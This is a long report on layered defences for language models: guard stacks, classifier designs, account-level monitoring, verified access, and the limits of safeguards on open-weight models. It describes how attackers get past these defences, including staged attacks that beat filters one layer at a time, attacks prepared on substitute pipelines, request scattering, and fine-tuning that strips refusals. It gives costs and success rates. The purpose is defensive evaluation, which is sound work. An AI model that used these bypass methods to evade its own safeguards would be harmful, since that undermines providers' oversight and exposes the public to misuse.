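Against the first attack, the output guards stopped nothing that the input guards had missed. The difference between 19% and 20% is one request and could easily be chance. Against the second attack, the two stages together did slightly better than they would if their failures were independent. An attacker can choose which attack to use, so an operator relying on the average across attacks would overestimate the protection.

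The check is more lenient when the attacker gets many attempts. One attempt may get past the input guards and a different one past the output guards, but a successful attack needs one attempt that passes both. If the stages were independent on every attempt, the measured remainder would be lower than the product in the table, so the overlap on the first attack is probably worse than it looks.

In the same results, a weak input filter filled a gap left by a stronger one. The weak filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and alone it cut ASR by only 19.2%. Prompt Guard 2 alone cut it by 54.0%. Together they cut it by 69.6%, more than the 62.8% expected if the two filters worked independently, because the weak filter caught almost all cases of one attack that Prompt Guard 2 often missed. By contrast, one of the output guards cut ASR by 15.8% alone, but adding it to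 the two best output guards raised their combined reduction only from 83.7% to 84.6%.

However, adding the weak filter to Prompt Guard 2 increased the loss of answer quality from 0.8% to 9.1%. An operator who expects only attacks in ordinary language would accept that loss for almost no extra protection.

### Results on newer models

Luo and Han repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two small models released in 2026, using 200 harmful requests, most of which weren't in the first set. They also sent 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neither model had refused any of these without the added defences.

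| Model and combination | Average cut in ASR | ASR of the most successful attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100% | 0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, answer quality | 92.3% | 1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low memory use | 90.4% | 21.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | 16.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer quality | 96.1% | 13% | 7.2% |
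| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low memory use | 84.8% | 57% | 1.2% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the middle and light options cut attack success by similar averages, 92.3% and 90.4%. But across all five attacks, the middle option let through three successes and the light option 44. The averages don't reflect this gap because they give each attack's percentage cut the same weight. One attack had originally succeeded on only four requests, so a single remaining success meant a cut of only 75%. Operators should ask for the results of each attack and pay most attention to the one that still works best.

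The larger combinations wrongly blocked about 20 of the 250 harmless requests, and the light combination blocked three. Luo and Han describe the extra refusals as extreme boundary cases, such as questions about a fictional character's credit card details. Ordinary traffic contains fewer of these, so most services would see lower rates. Despite its low false positive rate, the light combination had the largest loss of answer quality on both models. The tests for false positives and answer quality use different questions, and an operator should run both on its own traffic.

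CASCADE covers a fairly weak kind of attacker. Every attack is a single message from a user with black-box access, so the study doesn't cover attacks that build up over several messages or instructions hidden in documents. Luo and Han chose the attacks by how well they worked on undefended models and never tuned them to the guards. They left out the most advanced models because the attacks almost never succeeded on them in trial runs, leaving too little to measure. The results are reasonable for shortlisting combinations of defences, but they probably overstate how well those combinations would do against an attacker who studies them first.

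### An attacker who adapts to the layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested such an attacker on a stack of seven defences around Vicuna. Their main attack was an automated search that adapted to the defence it faced and ran for 30 rounds, with 24 candidate prompts in each. With no defence, it succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. An eight-billion-parameter guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and another defence reduced it to 65%. The other five had no effect distinguishable from chance.

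One of those five was a detector that reads the model's internal activity. It separated harmful from harmless requests well on ordinary prompts, but it blocked none of the attacked ones, because the search had changed them until the detector classified them as harmless. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the strong guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first attack's budget.

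The researchers also estimated the whole stack's performance from tests of the separate layers, and the estimates were too optimistic about both security and false refusals. The stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%. Vicuna is far behind current models, so these rates don't transfer to a modern service, but there is no reason to expect such estimates to be more reliable there. An operator therefore has to attack the assembled system and measure its false refusals.

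*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed specifically for layered defences. The team, mostly from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built an open-source pipeline with one filter for the inputs to Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and another for its outputs. The best filters were copies of Gemma 2, a general-purpose model, given written instructions and a few examples. They outperformed ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety filter that Google had trained from the same model.

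The test conditions favoured the defender. McKenzie and colleagues set the filters so strictly that they refused 15% of harmless requests, which few real services could tolerate. An ordinary attack that rewords each request up to 40 times never succeeded on a set of requests that are dangerous under any reading.

The team then tried a staged attack, in which the attacker finds a way past each layer separately and combines the results into one request.

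| Attack on the pipeline | What the attacker learns from the target | ASR, with up to 40 rewordings per request | Computing time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewording | The answer or refusal | 0% | None reported |
| Staged | Also which layer blocked each attempt | 71% | 507 GPU-hours |
| Staged, prepared on a substitute pipeline | The answer or refusal | 33% | 15 GPU-hours |

If processors rent for $3 an hour, preparing the first staged attack would cost about $1,500 and the second about $45. The second is also harder to notice, because the attacker does most of the work on their own machines. The 33% figure for this attack is slightly high, because the researchers saved time by checking their candidates against the target's individual layers, which a real attacker might not be able to do.

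The filters still had some value against the staged attack. The additions that fooled the filters also distracted the model, so the attack worked less well on the unprotected model than plain rewording did. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues caution that their pipeline used smaller models than commercial services do, and that they tested only English requests about weapons. But they found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, by attacking one component at a time.

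### Hiding which layer blocked a request

The gap between 71% and 33% suggests that providers should hide which layer blocked a request, although the two staged attacks also differed in other ways. Suppose, for example, that a pipeline has three layers and that one in 100 of an attacker's variations will beat any given layer. An attacker who learns which layer stopped each attempt can beat the layers one by one, keeping what works, in about 300 attempts on average. If the attacker learns only that an attempt failed, they have to beat all three layers at once, which takes about a million attempts if the layers are independent.

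Hiding which layer blocked a request takes more than a standard refusal message. An input filter returns a refusal sooner than the model does, so the response time reveals the layer. McKenzie and colleagues suggest sending every request through all the layers, even after one has flagged it, and having the model write the filters' refusals. This uses more computing power. Hiding the layer also prevents legitimate users from finding out whether to reword a question or complain about a filter, so the provider needs another way to handle complaints.

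These measures do little against an attack prepared on a substitute. To make such attacks harder, McKenzie and colleagues recommend that providers avoid using a publicly available model as a filter, or at least train it further on private data. They also advise against offering the filter as a separate public service, because attackers could practise on it without touching the main model. A company that buys its filter from a vendor should ask whether anyone else can buy or download it.

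An output filter can check an answer once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. Many services show the answer as it is written, so a filter that waits for the complete answer acts too late. With a filter that checks the text as it appears, the user may still see the start of a harmful answer, and could collect such fragments over several requests. But this filter also sees the harmful text before anything the attacker has added at the end to disguise it. McKenzie and colleagues tested only filters that read complete answers, so their results don't show which design is safer.

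### Whether enough layers could stop every jailbreak

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. Vassilev counts training-data cleaning, alignment training, filters, approval steps and monitoring as guardrails. He is a scientist at NIST, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published the proof in May 2026.

The proof adapts a 1931 theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. Vassilev looks at statements of the form "no program of length *n* or less can produce this forbidden prompt". For any *n*, the statement is true of infinitely many prompts, because only finitely many programs are that short and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text.

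Suppose the guardrails could verify one of these statements for a very large *n*. Someone could then write a short program that tries every possible prompt and proof until it finds a verified case, and prints that prompt. The program must contain *n*, but even a huge number takes little space to write down, so the program would be much shorter than *n*. It would print a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can produce. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails can't verify the statement even where it is true.

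Vassilev concludes from this that any finite set of guardrails will miss some forbidden prompts. He makes a similar argument for real models, which limit prompt length, and adds that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within the limit.

The argument is weakest where it moves from unprovable statements to successful jailbreaks. The statement in the proof is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about that. A system that refuses every request also has finite guardrails, yet nobody can jailbreak it. The conclusion is easier to defend for systems that have to be useful. Vassilev notes that a question about how people break banks' encryption could be a request for history, academic cryptography or instructions. If the wording is identical, no filter can allow the first two and always block the third. Practical testing also supports the conclusion,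 since Davies's team has broken every frontier model it has tried.

Even if the proof is correct, it shows only that a successful prompt exists, not how to find one, how many there are or what finding one would cost. FAR.AI's estimates for a universal jailbreak ran from $58 on one model to more than $14,200 on two others, and the proof applies equally to all of them. The proof therefore doesn't make better defences pointless, but it is a good reason to distrust a vendor who promises complete protection.

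Vassilev's practical advice follows from the difference between whether a jailbreak exists and how hard it is to find. According to NIST, he wants defenders to make finding new jailbreaks take more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates that block newly found attacks, and plans to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

Updates and recovery can make an attack unprofitable without preventing it. Suppose a fraudster spends $1,500 on a jailbreak that brings in $200 a day in wrongful refunds. The fraudster collects $6,000 if the shop takes 30 days to notice and fix the problem, but only $1,000, a $500 loss overall, if it takes five days. A daily limit on refunds would have a similar effect, and either measure may be cheaper than another filter.

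This doesn't work for irreversible harms, such as the spread of instructions for a weapon. A provider facing that risk has to spend far more on making the first jailbreak difficult.

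## Public APIs: defend a model that only the provider can change

A provider that sells access to a model over the internet should assume that some of its customers are attackers and that it knows almost nothing about them. Opening an account may take only an email address and a payment card. These attackers have only black-box access, but they can make many attempts and borrow each other's techniques. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected techniques from papers, code repositories, social media, forums and chat servers for *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates. They adapted most of these techniques because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation.

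The provider of a public API sees all the traffic to its model, can close accounts, and can change its filters within days of learning about a jailbreak. It needs these advantages because even the best-tested models break reliably under sustained automated attack, as Franco concludes in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, a researcher from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends fixing each jailbreak quickly and making it harder for malicious users to keep their access.

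### Turning written rules into a classifier

Classifiers do much of the filtering on large APIs, and one way to build them starts with a set of written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes this method, which Anthropic developed.

1. People write a list, called a constitution, of the kinds of content that are harmful and the kinds that are acceptable.
2. A language model uses the list to generate a large number of example requests and answers on both sides of the line.
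3. The developers vary these examples, so that the classifier sees each request in more forms, and add large pools of harmless text to reduce false positives.
4. They train the classifier on all of this and choose the score at which it blocks.

The provider can cover a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting for real ones from attackers.

The first version used one classifier to check the input and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. In Anthropic's automated test, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added about 24% to computing costs. That is a large cost to add to every request when hardly any customers ask the questions about weapons that the classifiers guard against.

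### A cheaper successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system to cut this cost and fix two weaknesses. Some attackers had got past the input classifier by scattering a harmful request through harmless text. Others had got the model to disguise its answer, and the output classifier couldn't recognise the disguise because it checked the answer without the request.

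The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It worked better than the old design but cost 50% more. To save money, the team put a small classifier in front of it to check all the traffic and pass on only the roughly 10% that looked suspicious. They could make the small classifier very cautious because a false alarm leads only to a second check instead of a refusal.

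In the final version, a linear probe replaces the small classifier. A probe is a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. The model already computes that activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

Paid testers tried to jailbreak each version into answering eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, an attack is high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

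| System | Computing cost, relative to the old design | High-risk attacks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

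The clearest result is the lower running cost. If the old design in the table cost about as much to run as the original did in 2025, the final version adds less than 1% to computing costs, compared with 24% for the old design.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall must have come from something other than the new structure, perhaps their choice of thresholds.

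The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk attack, but none that worked on all eight questions. One high-risk attack is too little data to show how much stronger the system has become. If the system were no better than the old design, the testers would have found three or four high-risk attacks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The results also depend on the testers' skill. They found no attack that worked on every question in the version with the small classifier either, but experts outside the paid programme found one with automated tools and a lot of effort.

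Disguising a request can also make the model's answers worse, which gives the defender some protection. Two of the attacks on the old design cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and 32%. But providers shouldn't count on this, because Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

The probe and the larger classifier also made mistakes that were less correlated than those of two classifiers of the same kind, so combining them caught more attacks. This agrees with Yang's finding that a different kind of check can add more than a second copy of a good one.

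### What the FAR.AI test measures

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares how well whole services resist common attacks. Its 67 techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The testers sent 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones through the providers' ordinary APIs. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the testers screened the combinations in stages. To count as a universal jailbreak, a combination had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in one of these domains, then 12 of 24 new ones, and finally 54 of 72.

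The costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from this test, which found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a cost of $24 for cyber, Grok's weakest domain. Grok 4.5 no longer had the biological jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had exposed in Grok 4.3, but it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every other domain. A provider that fixes one domain therefore needs to retest the others.

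The expert's combinations succeeded mostly in the same domains as the random search, so the random search was a good guide to where a model was weak. A provider without a large red team could use a cheap random search to decide which domains its experts should test.

Timm and colleagues make five recommendations to providers:

1. Monitor the model's reasoning and plans, which users don't see. These may reveal that the model is complying even when the final answer is in code.
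2. Monitor its internal activity, for example with probes.
3. Use independent input and output filters. They should understand common encodings and text inside images, and take the earlier conversation into account.
4. Train the model to rank instructions, so that a user's message can't switch off its safety behaviour.
5. Test combinations of techniques as well as each one separately, and turn every jailbreak that testers find into a template for future tests.

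Only the provider can carry out the first, second and fourth. A company that builds on the API can add filters and test combinations itself.

FAR.AI also turned its test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of attacks that any frontier model should withstand because other providers already use defences that stop them. A model that fails has a weakness its provider could have fixed. Passing shows much less, mainly because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the target. Those attacks need so many queries that they were too expensive to run on this scale.

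FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.5 either, but The Decoder reports that AISI's experts developed one in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request they tried, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards before FAR.AI's test, which may explain part of the difference.

GPT-5.6 Sol has a similar history. The security vendor Penligent reports in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* that, according to OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them. The universal cyber jailbreak that AI Frontiers mentioned in August may be one of these or a later one.

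The test's automated judges also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified, so the true number may be higher. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a particular criminal would spend.

Rankings also go out of date. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security company's rankings, later placed Grok 4.7 third for resistance to common attacks, with a score of 93.31, and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh, with 92.30. F5 and FAR.AI use different tests, so Grok 4.7's rank doesn't show that xAI has fixed the problems in Grok 4.5. A buyer should look for results on the exact model they plan to use and check which kinds of attack the test included.

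### Monitoring across requests

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) used an automated search to find universal jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. UK AISI thinks improving the classifiers may not be enough, because the search is a general method that attackers can rerun against the improved versions. It recommends monitoring traffic for suspicious patterns across many requests.

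A filter that judges each exchange separately keeps no record of failed attempts, so an attacker can keep trying with almost no penalty. Someone reviewing the whole account would see a long series of similar requests, most of them blocked. The researchers used accounts exempt from bans, and they note that a standard account would probably have been closed after repeated flags. Their results therefore show how the classifiers perform on their own.

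Suppose a search triggers 100,000 flags and the provider closes each account after 50 flags. The attacker then needs 2,000 accounts. If they can open that many, the provider has to look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment card or nearly identical text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

A fixed limit of 50 flags would also catch innocent customers. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a business that sends 20,000 legitimate requests a day would get about ten flags a day and lose its account within a week. The provider should also look at the share of each account's requests that the filter flags, which is 0.05% for the business but may be close to 100% for an attacker whose search has just begun. A person should review the account before the provider closes it, because a business may have thousands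 of users of its own.

This kind of monitoring requires records, which some customers don't want a provider to keep. Anthropic plans to offer a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and says the system will still prevent misuse. The company announced a gradual release from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without data retention. A provider that makes such exceptions should first find out who the customer is, because it may not be able to review their exchanges later.

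### Finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly

Providers can look for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue them after launch. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, takes measures against it and tests again.

But outsiders find jailbreaks too, and many have no good way to report them. AI Frontiers found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer any concrete way to do so. Their programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a finding, report it to other affected companies and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

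A provider can fix a jailbreak within days only if someone reads the report. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

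### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the suspension in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

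The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals immediately, wherever they were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government gave its approval on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

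Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. According to F5, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak, of a kind that affects every deployed model, shouldn't be a reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people were using. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. The severity scale that Anthropic drafted afterwards gives its lowest rating to jailbreaks that add nothing to what existing tools can do.

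There was also a case for caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the same abilities. Three days after the launch, officials couldn't easily have known whether the Amazon technique was an isolated gap or would lead to something worse. Most of the evidence that it was minor came from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in that conclusion. AI Frontiers complains more generally that developers grade jailbreaks themselves and have an incentive to understate them.

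The model's return didn't settle the dispute. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong, but that isn't a judgement on this particular jailbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the new limits as a response to the government's concerns, so officials may have lifted the controls because of the changes. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is still the most specific public evidence about severity, and it suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little. An independent tester could have made the same comparison within days.

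### What a wider safety margin costs

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. With this margin, a small classifier error or a minor jailbreak is more likely to expose something harmless than something dangerous. Fable 5 launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic says the Amazon technique falls within it.

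A hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier stops 90 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 500 legitimate ones. With a wide margin, it stops 98 and wrongly blocks 5,000. The wide margin thus blocks about 560 more legitimate requests for each extra harmful one it stops. That could be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but hardly to prevent another phishing email.

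The mistaken blocks also fall on a small group. The wide margin blocks only 0.5% of all traffic in this example, but if 1% of traffic is legitimate security work and all the mistakes fall there, it blocks half of that work.

Security work is hard to distinguish from attacks because both involve many of the same tasks. Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, red-teaming and work on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. It acknowledges that security professionals do these tasks daily and says their legitimacy depends on who does them and with what authorisation. A classifier that receives only text usually can't verify who is doing the work or whether they are authorised.

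After the suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder notes that users had already found the first release too restrictive. OpenAI made a similar choice. It says that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that this can get in the way of legitimate users.

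Both companies soften the effect by offering a weaker model. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry them on a less capable model. This works well if the danger comes from the best model's extra ability, since an attacker gets only the weaker answer. It is less helpful to legitimate users who chose the best model for a hard task.

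Anthropic has since narrowed the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The redirected requests had included everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, so much of the old margin affected people who posed no threat.

In September, Anthropic said that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets customers use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. A security team should still test the model on its own work, since it can't infer from a 60% reduction how many of its requests will fail.

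### Verified access

A provider can avoid some of this trade-off by keeping a wide margin for new accounts and a narrower one for customers whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's separate release of Mythos 5 is one example. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological capabilities for what it calls trusted defenders, and Anthropic has set up an access programme for biology with the US government.

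Verification works best if the provider does it before it needs the information. When the export controls arrived, Anthropic couldn't tell which customers they covered, so everyone lost access. A provider that had already verified its business customers might have kept some of them connected.

A sensible system might have three tiers. Anyone with an email address could use the model under the strictest filters and a low limit on requests. A verified company could have a higher limit and fewer false alarms. A security firm could apply for permission to use the model for penetration testing, with evidence that its clients had agreed to it. The provider should limit that permission to the tasks that need it, because a firm that tests websites doesn't need help with pathogens.

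Verified customers still need monitoring. An attacker can steal a trusted account or pay one of its users, and a jailbreak on a trusted account may expose more dangerous capabilities than one on an ordinary account. The provider should require strong login security, give each of the customer's employees separate credentials and set access to expire unless the customer renews it. A sudden change in an account's requests may be a better warning sign than any single request.

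### Fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the provider should screen a customer's training data before fine-tuning starts and test the tuned model before releasing it to the customer.

The provider can screen the data by running its existing classifiers over every example. This finds openly harmful material but may miss examples that are harmful only as a group. For instance, a thousand harmless exchanges in which the assistant never declines anything could teach a model to comply more readily. A company might collect such data without intending this effect, because it wants a more helpful assistant.

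After training, the provider should therefore test the original and tuned models on the same harmful requests and known jailbreaks. If the original refuses 190 of 200 and the tuned model only 140, the provider has a problem even though every training example passed the screening. It could add examples of refusals and train the model again, or decline to release it. It should keep some test requests private so that customers can't train a model to refuse only those.

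Providers should also retest the filters after every round of tuning. A classifier outside the model doesn't change when a customer tunes the model, which is a good reason to keep one. A probe relies on the model's internal activity, which tuning changes, so it may become less accurate. Providers may also want to offer the service only to verified customers.

### Building on someone else's API

A business that builds on an API inherits the provider's refusals, classifiers and monitoring, along with the model's weakness to prompt injection. In benchmark results posted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. For the online shop whose assistant reads product reviews, choosing a more resistant model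 might prevent more attacks than any filter the shop could add.

The provider's filters cover the harms the provider worries about, which may not be the ones that would hurt the business. For instance, Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics left out. Anthropic also doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt. The shop should therefore keep passwords and confidential prices out of the prompt and write its own rules against refund fraud.

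Customers can't see most of the provider's safeguards, and may not know when one has affected an answer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling users. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and made the restriction visible. A business should record every refusal and, where the API reports it, which model answered, because a weaker model may have replaced the one the business tested.

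Providers also change their filters often, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in July and August. To detect changes, the business can run a fixed set of a few hundred ordinary requests and known attacks every week. If more of the ordinary requests start to fail, it can complain to the provider with evidence. If more of the attacks succeed, it can tighten its own filters while it waits for a fix.

A model can also suddenly become unavailable. Businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it for almost three weeks, so anyone running an important service needs a second model ready. They should test that model in advance against the same attacks, with their own filters in place. Otherwise, an emergency switch could move all their customers from a model that resisted FAR.AI's attacks to one that someone can jailbreak for $58.

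Finally, the provider may see all of a business's users as one customer. If someone spends a night trying to jailbreak the shop's assistant, the flags count against the shop's account, and the provider might close it. The shop should ask whether it can attach a pseudonymous label for each user to its requests, so that the provider can tell them apart. The shop also needs to limit attempts and ban users itself, because the provider can't close accounts on the shop's website.

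## Open-weight models: separate the releaser's task from the operator's

The releaser, the developer who publishes a model's weights, gives up most of the advantages that protect a public API. It can't close an attacker's account, read the attacker's requests or tighten a filter after someone finds a jailbreak. The attacker has a complete copy of the model, can retrain it and can delete any filter that came with it. The operator, which downloads the model and runs it on its own servers for staff or customers, has a different problem. It still controls the accounts, filters, permissions and logs, but attackers can practise on identical weights before sending it any requests.

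A jailbreak test of the published model is useful to an operator whose users can only send text, but it is a poor guide to the releaser's risk. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals and doesn't need a jailbreak.

### Why refusals are cheap to remove

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Alignment training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place, and a little more training can undo the alignment. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who describe the usual effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

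Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, demonstrated this on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its abilities on general benchmarks. OpenAI's engineers had better tools than most attackers, but outsiders have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker can download one instead of doing the training.

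The releaser can't undo a release either. It can delete the files from its own site and publish a safer version, but copies of the old version will remain and nobody has to install the new one. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone, but the releaser of an open-weight model can't do that, so its safeguards also have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Training a model to resist retraining

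Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer typically simulates an attacker's changes and adjusts the weights so that harmful abilities are hard to recover. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when it deals with a harmful topic.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. Each step is one small adjustment to the weights after the model has seen a batch of examples, so several hundred steps take little work. They did not test TAR, a well-known tamper-resistant method, partly because earlier studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

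Retraining can also remove these safeguards by accident. Circuit-broken models quickly lost their protection when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text. An operator that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore weaken the safeguards, and should repeat its safety tests after any fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some.

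The filter kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a keyword list, which was more than 91% of the pretraining data. The strictest version removed all the rest. In the final part of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the strict filter would have removed, which lowered the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models knew much less about the target topics, and the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

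The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge.

That attack still cost only roughly $100, for about 17 hours on two processors at $3 an hour each. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think the training data would be harder to get. The documents they used came from a project that deliberately covered fairly harmless material, and its datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Data for a real weapon might cost more, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

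Filtering also fails when the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. An attacker who already has the right passage needs less help from a model, so this gap may matter less than it seems. It matters more if the model can find and combine sources that the attacker couldn't understand.

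Filtering training data seems to suit facts better than behaviour. Other teams filtered out toxic text, and their models weren't consistently harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from almost anything. Filtering would probably do little against fraud either, because a fraudulent email uses the same language as an honest one.

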